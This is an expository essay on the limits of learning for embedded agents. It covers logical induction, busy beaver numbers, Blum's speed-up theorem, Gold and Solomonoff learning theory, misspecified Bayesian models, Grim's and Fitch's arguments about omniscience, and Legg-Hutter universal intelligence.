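Garrabrant and colleagues limit the bookies in their solution, logical induction. They treat a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. The reasoner posts new prices every day and has to buy and sell at them. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published everything PA can prove in at most n characters.

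Each trader is a program that produces a rule each day for how many shares to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far, including that day's. Its running time on day n must grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

We value a trader's holdings under every way of assigning "true" and "false" to the statements that the theorems published so far don't rule out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit.

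For example, a reasoner that always priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents would fail this test. A trader could buy one share a day. If the proof came out on day 10, the trader would have risked less than five dollars and would gain 50 cents a day forever after that.

Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose PA proves that at least one of two statements is true but can't prove either one. If their prices are 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 50 cents, and the pair must be worth at least a dollar.

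### Prices that nobody can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices. Suppose a single trader buys shares in a statement below 60 cents and sells them above 60. The reasoner can set the price at 60, where the trader does nothing. If the trader buys at any price, the reasoner can charge a full dollar, which leaves no profit. When the trader deals in many statements at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a relative of the one behind reflective oracles, guarantees that suitable prices exist. The theorem requires continuity, which is why orders have to be continuous. The program searches for prices close enough to the ideal ones that the trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever statements are true, and so no more than a dollar in total.

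The program then combines all the efficient traders into a single firm. It gives each trader a budget and reduces any order that could exceed it. It also scales down each trader's orders, more so for traders later in the list, to keep the firm's total possible losses finite. If any trader could exploit the market, its scaled-down version would still make unlimited gains, which the others' limited losses couldn't cancel, so the firm would exploit the market too. But the program sets each day's prices to keep the firm from ever gaining more than a dollar, so no trader in it can exploit the market.

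The search for prices works by brute force and is far too slow for practical use. Garrabrant and colleagues offer it as an ideal against which to compare practical methods.

### What a logical inductor learns

Every price eventually settles. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and gain 20 cents each time. The final prices also obey the laws of probability, and they are a dollar for every theorem and zero for every contradiction. So a logical inductor approaches logical omniscience, at least about what its axioms can prove.

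The inductor often prices a statement correctly long before the statement is proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists, so the only way to confirm each case is to run the program. After enough confirmed cases, a trader can profit by buying shares in later cases before they are confirmed. The inductor learns to give the nth case a high price by day n, even if the run takes a million years to finish. If it finds no pattern, its prices come to match the right frequency. For distant digits of pi, assuming that no efficient method predicts them, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

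An inductor also learns what its own current prices are. Trouble could come from a statement that amounts to "my price on day n is below 80 cents". The statement is worth a dollar if its price that day is below 80 cents, and nothing otherwise. For a series of such statements, one for each day, the prices approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side they will fall on. A reflective oracle handles the contrary machine in much the same way, but an inductor is an ordinary program.

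Finally, an inductor learns to trust its future beliefs. The probability it gives a statement today approaches the probability it expects to give it later, so it doesn't keep predicting that it will become more confident. If it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 95%, then on that supposition it already gives the statement about 95% or more. This is close to the kind of trust Skyrms requires for Good's theorem, so by the inductor's own estimates, more time to think should be worth having if it is free.

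The inductor's trust in its later prices has a sensible exception. A statement might amount to "my price for this statement next year will be below 50 cents". If the inductor supposes that the price will be exactly 50 cents, the statement must be false, so the inductor gives it a probability near zero instead of 50%. The trust holds only when the supposition about the later price is slightly imprecise.

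All these guarantees concern the long run, so an inductor can give any particular statement an absurd probability today and for a very long time afterwards.

### No timetable for the answers

No program can compute the final prices directly, because they obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a probability of one. By the list-building argument, such probabilities are not computable. The final prices are still limit-computable, because the daily prices converge to them.

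There isn't even a computable bound on how long this takes. Suppose a program could name a deadline for any statement and any margin, such that if the statement is a theorem, its price stays within that margin of a dollar after the deadline. We could then test whether any statement is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

- The first looks for a proof of the statement.
- The second tries smaller and smaller margins, looking for a day after the deadline when the price is still too low.

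If the statement is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the second search succeeds, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the final price of a non-theorem is always below a dollar. We would therefore have a general test for provability in arithmetic, and no such test exists. We can work out a deadline for some statements, but no program can do so for all of them.

Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a good method for refining beliefs about logic can never be finished, since thinking for longer always reveals more facts. But for some questions, more time doesn't help. An inductor that uses PA learns to expect no contradiction in proofs up to any length it can calculate, yet its price for "PA is consistent" stays between zero and a dollar forever, because PA neither proves nor disproves the statement. Garrabrant and colleagues also point out that no computable method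 with consistent beliefs in the limit can always approach certainty about a general claim after seeing enough cases confirmed without exception, though one might want a reasoner to do so.

### Busy beavers

The busy beaver numbers provide examples of both difficulties, the answers that take too long and the ones that the axioms can't reach. They come from a competition that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 for Turing machines. Such a machine moves along an endless tape of squares, each containing a 0 or a 1, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. A table gives its next move for each state and symbol. This machine has two states:

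| State | If the square contains 0 | If the square contains 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write 1, move right, switch to B | Write 1, move left, switch to B |
| B | Write 1, move left, switch to A | Halt |

If it starts in state A on a tape of zeros, it halts on its sixth step, leaving four 1s. Some other two-state machines run for ever, but none that halts takes more than six steps, so the second busy beaver number, BB(2), is 6. In general, BB(n) is the most steps that any n-state machine can take before halting if it starts on a tape of zeros.

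The next two values are 21 and 107. The fifth is 47,176,870, which a mostly amateur online group established in 2024, decades after the first four. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes the computer-checked proof, which determines whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts.

Anyone who knows BB(n) can run an n-state machine on a tape of zeros for BB(n) steps to find out whether it ever halts. If it hasn't halted by then, it never will. A program that computed BB(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. Each number still follows from its definition, so finding it requires no observation. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) concludes that however sophisticated AI systems become, any given algorithm will leave some of these problems unsolved.

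Nobody knows BB(6). According to Quanta Magazine (2025), researchers showed in 2022 that it has too many digits to write down, even with one digit on every atom in the universe. An agent that learned the number couldn't use it to test a machine, because it could never run the machine for that long.

By August 2026, researchers had reduced the 230 quadrillion or so six-state machines to 1,094 unresolved ones. Dos Santos and colleagues describe one of these, Antihydra, whose behaviour comes down to a small calculation with a counter that starts at 0 and a number that starts at 4:

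- If the number n is even, replace it with 3n/2 + 2 and add 2 to the counter.
- If n is odd, replace it with (3n + 3)/2 and subtract 1 from the counter. If the counter is already at 0, halt instead.

The number goes 4, 8, 14, 23, 36, 56, 86, 131, and by then the counter has reached 11. If odd and even numbers keep turning up about equally often, the counter will rise by half a point per step on average and is very unlikely ever to get back to zero. This is a good reason to think that Antihydra never halts, but it isn't a proof, and Dos Santos and colleagues list the question as unresolved.

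They also built a system around Google's Gemini models that found exact arithmetic rules of this kind for eleven other unresolved machines, and proved the rules correct in the proof-checking language Lean. The rules turn the question of whether each machine halts into a definite problem in arithmetic, but don't answer it. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly newsletter, reports a clear rise in the number of six-state machines solved in September 2026, and attributes much of it to AI.

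### Machines beyond the standard axioms

The standard axioms of set theory cannot settle how some Turing machines behave, however long anyone thinks. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presented the first explicit example, which had 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the smallest known size as 215 states, reached on 21 October 2026. The record was 432 states at the start of that month and fell four times in under two weeks, the last three with help from language models.

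The 215-state machine goes through all proofs from the axioms of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. (Adding the axiom of choice doesn't change which machines one can prove never halt.) If ZF is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but ZF can't prove that the machine runs for ever, because it would then have proved its own consistency.

So a consistent ZF can't prove the value of BB(215) either. If it proved that the value was some number b, it could also prove, by working through the steps, that this machine is still running after b steps. It could then prove that the machine never halts, which ZF can't do.

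ZF can prove the value of BB(5), so the first value it cannot prove lies somewhere between BB(6) and BB(215). Aaronson has conjectured that ZF fails by BB(20), and PA by BB(10). An agent could adopt stronger axioms, as the last section described, and might then prove a few more values. But for any sound system whose axioms a program can list, there is some number of states for which the system cannot prove the value. To get further values, an agent needs new axioms and a reason to believe them, as well as more time.

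### Problems with no fastest program

An agent may have more to work out even when it already has a program that always gives the right answer, because a faster program might exist. In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program.

Blum's speed-up theorem guarantees that, for whatever size of improvement we choose, there is a yes-or-no problem for which every correct program can be replaced by another correct program that is faster by that much on all but a finite number of inputs. If we choose an exponential improvement, and one program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on a large enough input, another takes at most 1,000, and a third takes at most about ten.

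The proof uses a diagonal argument. We list all programs and go through the inputs in order. At each input, we look for a program on the list that answers too quickly, define the correct answer as the opposite of its answer, and cross it off. No fast program can then be right about every input. A solver has to simulate the programs on the list, and the early ones take longest to check because they have the longest time limits. But we cross off each program at most once, so a finite table can record what happens to the first hundred programs, and a solver with that table never has to simulate them. A solver with a table for the first thousand is faster still, and so on without end.

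This is a contrived problem, and the theorem doesn't give a general method for making the tables, because no program can always determine whether a program still on the list will ever be crossed off. A faster solver may also be no better on the finite number of exceptions, which could include every input a physical agent ever meets. For a given computer and a finite set of inputs, some program must take the fewest steps in total. Blum's theorem therefore rules out a last improvement for an agent that has to handle inputs of every size, but not for one that only has to handle a finite set of them.

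### Which questions matter?

An agent that only wants to choose well arguably doesn't need to answer most of these questions, because they will never affect what it does. A delivery robot doesn't need to know whether Antihydra halts to decide when to recharge. A fully optimised agent could leave endless questions unanswered and still have no better policy available.

Logical induction isn't designed for such an agent. Garrabrant and colleagues want a good reasoner to concentrate on claims that bear on a decision, and to think about them only until the right choice is clear. They trace this idea to the statistician Leonard Savage, and acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't do it. It prices all kinds of statements and has no way to concentrate on the useful ones. The reasoner can also lose money on any kind of error, because it has to trade with anyone at its posted prices, whereas an agent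 that can refuse a bet on Antihydra loses nothing by being ignorant of it.

The reply is especially strong for questions about what happens eventually. People who run a program usually want to know only whether it will finish this week. A logical inductor can do better than simply waiting, because it learns not to expect programs that never halt to finish within any time limit it can calculate. Even someone who bet that Antihydra never halts could collect only if a proof were found. If the accepted axioms could neither prove nor disprove the claim, no proof from them would settle the bet.

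A logical question matters when the answer would change which action is best and the agent can get it in time to use it. A 600-digit number determines its own factors, but for most such numbers nobody has a reason to find them. If the number protects a bank's messages, a thief could profit from finding its factors, so the bank has a reason to find out how quickly a thief could do it. Rivals can make many other questions matter in the same way. For example, a chess player may lose to an expert by stopping their analysis at a point that would be safe against a beginner.

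It can also be hard to tell in advance which questions will matter. Mathematicians studied the factors of whole numbers for more than two thousand years before anyone based a widely used cipher on them, in the 1970s. An agent can estimate how likely an answer is to be useful and ignore questions that seem unpromising, but it will sometimes ignore one worth answering, just as an optimal player at the slot machines sometimes abandons a good machine.

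## Can a learner know that it has finished?

A learner can have the right answer without being able to tell that it does. Learning theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when E. Mark Gold asked what it takes to learn a language from examples.

### Guessing a hidden set

*Formal Learning Theory*, an entry in the Encyclopedia of the Sciences of Learning, introduces the subject with a game. One player secretly picks a finite set of whole numbers and reads out its members forever, in any order and with any repeats, as long as each member comes up at least once. After each number, the learner guesses the set. The learner wins if only finitely many of its guesses are wrong.

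The learner can always win by guessing the set of numbers it has heard so far. Suppose the hidden set is {7, 8, 9}:

| Number read out | Guess |
|---|---|
| 7 | {7} |
| 7 | {7} |
| 9 | {7, 9} |
| 9 | {7, 9} |
| 7 | {7, 9} |
| 8 | {7, 8, 9} |
| 8 | {7, 8, 9} |

From the sixth number on, the learner is always right. But it would have heard the same numbers if the set were {7, 8, 9, 10} and the other player were holding back the 10. Another million numbers without a 10 wouldn't rule that out, because the rules don't limit how long the player can hold a number back.

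In 1967 Gold used the term "identification in the limit" for this kind of success, in which the learner's guesses eventually settle on the true hypothesis, whichever one it is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had the same idea independently. Schulte (2005) writes in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference* that an inquirer can possess the truth without being certain of it, and quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

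Gold also defined finite identification, in which the learner must eventually announce that it has finished, and be right. The learner can't do this for the hidden set, because a larger set could always have produced the same numbers. But if the other player reveals beforehand that the set has exactly three members, the learner can announce its answer at the sixth number, even though it hears the same numbers and makes the same guess as before.

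### When certainty is possible

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains the difference with two properties, both relative to a list of hypotheses that the learner takes to include the truth:

- A hypothesis is verifiable if, whenever it is true, the evidence eventually rules out everything else on the list.
- A hypothesis is refutable if, whenever it is false, the evidence eventually rules it out.

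"All ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable. One white raven would disprove it, but no number of black ones could prove it.

A learner can finish and know it if and only if every hypothesis on the list is verifiable. If they all are, the learner can wait until the evidence rules out all but one. Otherwise, some hypothesis could be true without the evidence ever excluding all the alternatives, so any announcement that the learner had finished would risk being wrong.

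A learner can become certain in some worlds but not in others. Suppose emeralds are either always green, or green until some day and blue from then on. A learner that sees the first blue emerald on day 40 knows the whole truth. If emeralds are always green, the learner can guess this on the first day and be right for ever, but it will never be sure. A learner that refused to generalise until it was certain would never give an answer in that world.

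Even identification in the limit is sometimes impossible. Suppose the hidden set may be any finite set of whole numbers or the set of all whole numbers. The other player repeats 0 until the learner guesses {0}, which it must eventually do because {0} could be the answer. The player then alternates between 0 and 1 until the learner guesses {0, 1}, then adds 2, and so on. Every whole number eventually comes up, so the true answer is the set of all whole numbers, but the learner keeps returning to finite sets and never settles on it.

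The learner can win if it also hears which numbers are not in the set, as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains. It guesses "all whole numbers" until it hears of a missing one, and after that it knows that the set is finite. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) instead lets the learner give a short list of guesses, as long as the truth is always on the list from some point on. Here two guesses are enough, "the numbers so far" and "all whole numbers". One of them will eventually be right and stay right, but the learner may never know which.

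### A sequence that defeats the predictor

Any programmer could write a winning strategy for Gold's game, but prediction is harder for programs. In 1963 Putnam criticised the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of inductive reasoning. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, reduces Putnam's argument to two conditions that no method can jointly meet: a universal method of prediction should eventually pick up any computable pattern, and it should itself be computable.

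The proof uses the construction that ruled out a computable replacement for AIXI: run the predictor and always add the bit it does not expect. Suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie:

| Sequence so far | Prediction | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is the simple pattern 101010…, but the predictor gets every bit wrong. A programmer could add a rule that continues any alternating sequence of two or more bits. The same procedure would then produce a new sequence, starting 1001101, and the improved predictor would get every bit of that wrong too.

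Each of these sequences is computable because the predictor is. Another program can therefore generate the sequence and so predict it perfectly. A predictor might never encounter the sequence that defeats it, but it still can't work for every computable pattern.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that meets Putnam's first condition but not the second. Like AIXI, it averages the predictions of every computable process that could be producing the sequence, giving more weight to simpler ones. If a computable process is producing the sequence, even one that involves chance, the predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

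Sterkenburg also proves a limit on the predictor's total loss. We can measure the loss on each bit as −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to it, so a forecast of 50% costs one unit and a correct forecast of 100% costs nothing. For any hypothesis in the mixture:

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of the hypothesis − log₂(starting weight of the hypothesis)

This holds because the probability the mixture gives a whole sequence is a sum, and one of its terms is the hypothesis's weight multiplied by the probability the hypothesis gives that sequence. Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024 and predicts every bit with certainty. The mixture can then lose at most ten units in total, so it can give the correct bit a probability of 50% or less at most ten times.

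A learner that knew this number could count its mistakes and know after the tenth that it would make no more. But the number depends on which hypothesis is true, which the learner doesn't know. After a million zeros, "zeros for ever" has far more weight than "a million zeros, then ones for ever", but both fit the evidence. The theorem limits how many mistakes are left, but it doesn't determine when the last one will happen.

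Putnam's argument implies that no program can carry out Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff accepted this, and held that a prediction method can be computable or able to find any computable pattern, but not both. His predictor's forecasts are only limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge on them. Sterkenburg points out that a later estimate isn't necessarily better than an earlier one, and that anyone using the estimates has to decide when to act on one. If a program makes that decision, the procedure is a computable predictor, so it fails to predict some computable sequence. The learner therefore can't always tell when it has finished calculating a single forecast, let alone when it has finished learning.

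Solomonoff suggested that his method could still serve as a "gold standard" for practical ones. Sterkenburg is sceptical, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the ideal under some choice of programming language and time limit. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two defences of the method conflict. The first is that the choice of language doesn't matter because different versions agree in the long run, and the second is that uncomputability doesn't matter because one can use approximations. They conflict because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the ideal.

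Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists, and that designers should instead study the assumptions built into the methods they have. That seems right for any learner someone could build. Solomonoff's convergence theorem still holds for the ideal predictor, but a real learner can't use it to work out how much it has left to learn.

### Powerful predictors are complicated

A designer might give up on predicting every computable sequence and aim to predict all the reasonably simple ones. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) examines how complicated such a predictor would have to be. Legg counts a predictor as learning a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

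A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros. But a predictor that learns every sequence with Kolmogorov complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of roughly n. This follows from Putnam's construction, in which adding a little code to a predictor gives a program that generates a sequence the predictor fails to learn. That sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor.

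Predictors of about this complexity do exist. For sequences of complexity up to 1,000 bits, the predictor needs one extra fact, the number of programs of up to 1,000 bits that keep producing output for ever. It runs all programs up to that length side by side until that many have produced enough bits, then predicts with one whose output matches the sequence so far. At first these may include programs that later stop, but eventually only the ones that keep producing output for ever produce enough bits.

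The extra fact is a number with at most about 300 digits, but no program can calculate such numbers for every n. If one existed, a short program could construct arbitrarily powerful predictors, which the complexity result rules out.

One also can't find these predictors by proof. Suppose a program searches through all proofs from some set of axioms until it finds a proof that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to complexity n, then prints that predictor. The search program can be short, since even n = 1,000,000,000 takes only about 30 bits to write down. But the predictor it prints must have a complexity of about n. For large n, a short program can't print something that complex, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that with reasonable choices the limit is around n = 1,000. The argument assumes that the axioms prove nothing false about predictors.

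Someone who had such a predictor could therefore never prove how powerful it was. Legg expects that developing very general predictors will at some point become mainly experimental.

These results may matter less in practice, because the sequences that require complicated predictors are extremely hard to compute. Legg proves that a single simple predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, for all large enough n. But this predictor is far too slow to use. For a faster predictor, Putnam's construction gives a sequence that it fails to learn, and that takes only slightly longer to compute than its predictions. A physical learner with a time limit can therefore miss patterns that a slightly faster one could learn.

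### Is this the shortest explanation?

A learner could also stop looking for a simpler explanation if it knew that it had the shortest program that reproduces its observations. The first section showed that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. A learner might still settle for a certifier that confirms that some programs are the shortest for their output, gives no answer about others, and is never wrong.

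The same proof limits even this. If the certifier is L bits long, a search program could run it on every possible program, a few steps at a time, until the certifier certified one longer than 2L + 1,000 bits. The search program could then run that program and produce the same output. But the search program would itself be shorter than 2L + 1,000 bits, so the certificate would be wrong. A certifier that is never wrong therefore cannot certify any program longer than 2L + 1,000 bits.

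The difficulty comes from shorter programs that are still running. One of them might still print the learner's observations, and the learner can't always tell whether a program will ever stop. The learner can know that a new explanation is shorter than its old one, but beyond a certain length it can't know that an explanation is the shortest.

A learner may not need to know that it has finished, because it can predict perfectly even with an explanation twice as long as necessary. Sterkenburg argues that Solomonoff induction converges because it gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and that its preference for simplicity adds nothing to this guarantee.

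### Confidence in a wrong model

We have assumed so far that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. If it isn't, economists call the learner's model misspecified. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, describe how a Bayesian agent's beliefs then come to concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(true probability / hypothesis's probability) over what actually happens.

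Suppose a slot machine pays out on 60% of pulls, but an agent considers only two possibilities, 50% and 80%, and thinks them equally likely. Their divergences from the truth are:

- 50%: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020
- 80%: 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) ≈ 0.105

The 50% hypothesis is closer to the truth, so the agent will come to believe it. After watching other people win 60 pulls out of 100, the agent gives odds of about 4,700 to 1 in favour of 50%. It is 99.98% sure of something false, and more evidence will usually make it surer. If somebody offers it a machine known to pay out 55% of the time, it will choose that machine and win less often.

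Demski and Garrabrant warn that misspecified beliefs may also never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent thinks it must land heads either 40% or 60% of the time. The agent is over 99% sure of 60% whenever heads are ahead by 12, and equally sure of 40% whenever tails are ahead by 12. If the tosses go on for ever, it will switch between these two beliefs infinitely many times.

An agent's own actions can make such mistakes harder to notice. Esponda and colleagues mention a teacher who doesn't understand regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The teacher praises pupils after their best work and criticises them after their worst. Praised pupils then tend to do worse and criticised pupils better, so the teacher concludes that criticism works and praise doesn't. With more years of teaching, the teacher sees more apparent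 evidence for this conclusion.

The agent at the slot machine could catch its mistake by checking how well its favourite hypothesis fits. If the machine paid out half the time, the chance of 600 or more wins in 1,000 pulls would be less than one in a billion. The agent could also reserve 1% of its prior for the possibility that the machine has some other payout rate, with all rates equally likely. After 600 wins in 1,000 pulls, it would favour this possibility over a 50% payout rate by more than 400,000 to 1.

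Such checks are well worth making, but they find only errors that affect the evidence so far. If the owner plans to change the payout rate next month, today's results may fit a fixed rate perfectly. The agent could add changing rates to its hypotheses, but only if it thought of the possibility or used a class of hypotheses broad enough to include it.

### Learning from a closed list

In a closed world, where the learner has a complete list of the possibilities, these problems can disappear. Suppose three programs print 0000…, 0101… and 0010…, and a learner knows that one of them is producing its observations. Any two of these sequences differ within the first three bits, so the learner can work out before it has seen anything that three bits will be enough to identify the program. The same method works for any finite list of programs that print different endless sequences. Putnam's construction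 isn't a problem here, because the learner knows that the sequence that would defeat it isn't on the list.

A finite list of possibilities isn't always enough for a learner to know that it has finished. If the hidden set in Gold's game is either {7} or {7, 8}, a learner that has heard only 7 can't be sure that 8 won't come up later, unless it can ask whether 8 is in the set. When chance is involved, the learner may have to accept some risk of error. If a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, the learner can stop once either heads or tails is 12 ahead, with less than a 1% chance of being wrong, but no finite number of tosses will rule out either possibility.

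So a learner can sometimes finish and know it, at least if its knowledge of the list counts as knowledge. An embedded agent would need to know several things to be sure that it was in such a case:

- **The list is complete.** Observations can't establish this, because any evidence that fits a hypothesis on the list also fits an unlisted one that behaves differently from tomorrow.
- **Its observations and memories are accurate.** Its sensors and memory are part of the world, and a fault in them could make one hypothesis look like another. Adding every possible fault to the list may leave hypotheses that the agent can't tell apart.
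- **It has worked out correctly what each hypothesis predicts.** It can check particular calculations, but it can't prove in general that its own reasoning is sound.

Designers can supply some of this knowledge. If they built an agent for noughts and crosses and told it the rules, it could be right to stop learning about the game. But its certainty would depend on whether the designers had told it the truth and whether anybody later changed the rules. It could also reasonably stop without being certain, if it was 99.9% sure of the list and further checking wasn't worth the effort.

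The agent could also try to complete its list by including every possible state of a world up to some size. It wouldn't have to store them all, since a short program can generate them. But it would have to know how large its world was, and even a world of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, far too many to check one by one. By Breuer's theorem, some of those states would also look the same to an agent inside that world, so it couldn't always narrow the list down to one.

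## Could there be a final state of intelligence?

An agent that knows the rules of noughts and crosses and plays perfectly has reached a final state as far as that game is concerned. No further observing, experimenting or thinking could improve its play. A final state of intelligence would extend this to everything an agent might believe or do. Such a state could mean that the agent knows everything, that it performs as well as possible, or that it has nothing left worth looking for. An agent might reach one of these without the others.

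### Is there a set of all truths?

The philosopher Patrick Grim has argued since 1988 that no being could know everything. Grim was thinking of God, but the argument applies to any knower. It uses Georg Cantor's theorem that every set has more subsets than members. A set with three members, for example, has eight subsets, counting the empty one and the whole set.

The theorem holds for infinite sets too. Suppose every subset of a set could be matched with a different member of that set. A matched member may or may not belong to the subset it is matched with. Collect all those that don't. This collection is a subset, so it must be matched with some member m. If m is in the collection, it belongs to its own subset, so it shouldn't be there. If m isn't in the collection, it should be. The matching is therefore impossible.

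Grim, in *Problems with Omniscience*, applies this to truths:

1. Everything an omniscient being knows forms a set of truths, T.
2. Each subset of T has its own truth, for example that "snow is white" belongs to that subset, or that it doesn't.
3. T has more subsets than members.
4. There are therefore more truths than T contains, so the being doesn't know them all.

Adding the missing truths to T doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the larger set.

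*Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (Plantinga and Grim, 1993) contains the letters in which the two argued about this. Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, rejected the first step. He argued that an omniscient being has to know every true proposition, but the propositions needn't form a set, since we can say that every proposition is either true or not true without first collecting them. Grim replied with a version of the argument that uses properties and relations in place of sets. Plantinga then rejected the premise that produces the diagonal case, that a suitable property always exists for the things that fail to match. In some cases this would have to be the property of not applying to oneself, which applies to itself exactly if it doesn't.

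Plantinga also argued that Grim's reasoning defeats itself. Proving that no proposition is about all propositions requires a premise about all propositions, and if the conclusion is true, no such premise exists. Grim admired this objection but answered that he doesn't need to state a general conclusion. Whenever somebody offers a particular collection of truths as complete, he can point to a truth it leaves out. In *The Being That Knew Too Much* (2000), Grim admits to serious second thoughts about the nature of the argument, though he doesn't think they save omniscience.

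*Grim, Omniscience, and Cantor's Theorem* (Lembke, 2012) sides with Plantinga. *Truth without truths* (Catterson, 2023) argues that "truth" and "proposition" aren't suited to sorting things into kinds, so the lack of a set of all truths wouldn't matter. Grim has explored logics that might allow a totality of truths, but they give up either the rule that every statement is true or false or the rule that none is both. He thinks giving up either rule would do more damage than giving up omniscience.

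An embedded agent falls short of omniscience for much simpler reasons. It can store only finitely many statements, and no program can list even the truths of arithmetic. Many of the truths in Grim's proof are useless, since hardly any decision depends on whether "snow is white" belongs to some collection of truths.

Another of Grim's arguments matters more to an agent inside its world. It uses an example devised by the philosopher John Perry, in which a shopper, here Grim himself, follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the person who is making a mess. He then notices that the torn bag is in his own trolley. He has learned "I am making a mess", which isn't the same as learning that Patrick Grim is making a mess, because he could know the second without the first if he had forgotten his own name. Perry holds that both express the same fact in different ways. Whether or not Perry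 is right, an agent could have a complete description of the world, including every agent in it, and still have to find out which of them it was.

### One unknown truth makes another unknowable

A hope that seems more modest is that each truth could be known by someone at some time. In 1963, Frederic Fitch published a short proof that if every truth can be known, then each truth is known by someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) traces the proof to an anonymous 1945 referee's report, whose author was later identified as the logician Alonzo Church.

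Suppose that a certain oak had an even number of leaves at noon on 1 May 1650, and that nobody ever knows this. Then the following statement is true: "The number of leaves was even, and nobody ever knows that it was." But nobody can know the whole statement:

1. Someone who knew it would know both halves.
2. From the first half, they would know that the number was even.
3. People can know only what is true, so from the second half it follows that nobody ever knows that the number was even.
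4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other.

So if there is a truth that nobody ever knows, there is also a truth that nobody could know. This is a serious problem for philosophers who define truth as what people could in principle verify.

Timothy Williamson pointed out that these philosophers could avoid this conclusion by adopting intuitionistic logic, in which two negations don't cancel out. They would have to accept that there is no truth that nobody knows, but not that every truth is known to somebody. The oak is still a problem for them, because under this logic their principle implies that a statement is false if nobody ever knows it. Nobody ever knows whether the number of leaves was even or odd, so they would have to conclude that it was neither.

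Dorothy Edgington suggested that the knower could live in a different possible situation. If a botanist had counted the leaves, she might have known that, in the actual course of events, the number was even and nobody counted. Williamson objected that nothing connects the botanist to our course of events, so it is hard to see how her thoughts could be about it. Neil Tennant instead limits the principle to truths that somebody could know without contradiction. Critics call this restriction ad hoc. Tennant replies that the interesting question is whether any truths are unknowable for other reasons.

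Tennant's reply seems right for an agent that is trying to learn as much as possible, because Fitch's unknowable truth is not a separate obstacle. If somebody had counted the leaves, the longer statement would have been false, leaving nothing to know about it. The proof shows that if an agent leaves any question unanswered, there is some truth it could not have known. When the slot-machine player gives up on a good machine, "This machine is good, and the player never finds out" is true. An inspector could know this, but the player can't.

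### A scale with a maximum

An agent that only wants to choose well doesn't need to know everything. A final state could instead be the best possible performance, if there is a single scale on which to measure it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed one. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they measure it by this sum over all computable worlds:

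intelligence = sum of 2^(−K) × V

Here K is the Kolmogorov complexity of a world, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that world, which is at most 1. Simpler worlds get more weight, as in AIXI's prior.

Generality matters a great deal on this scale. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, because chess is only one fairly complex world and Deep Blue does badly in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation would score higher.

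A high score doesn't guarantee success. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who puts twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. The player gets the note for "yes" and loses it for "no". A clever player soon learns to say "yes" every time, unaware that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth note. "Yes" is still the intelligent answer, even though a duller player might survive by saying "no".

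AIXI gets the highest possible score, because it maximises expected reward under these same weights. So the scale has a maximum, and mathematicians can describe the agent that reaches it. But AIXI has this score before it has observed anything and goes on learning afterwards, so an agent with the maximum score has not necessarily finished learning.

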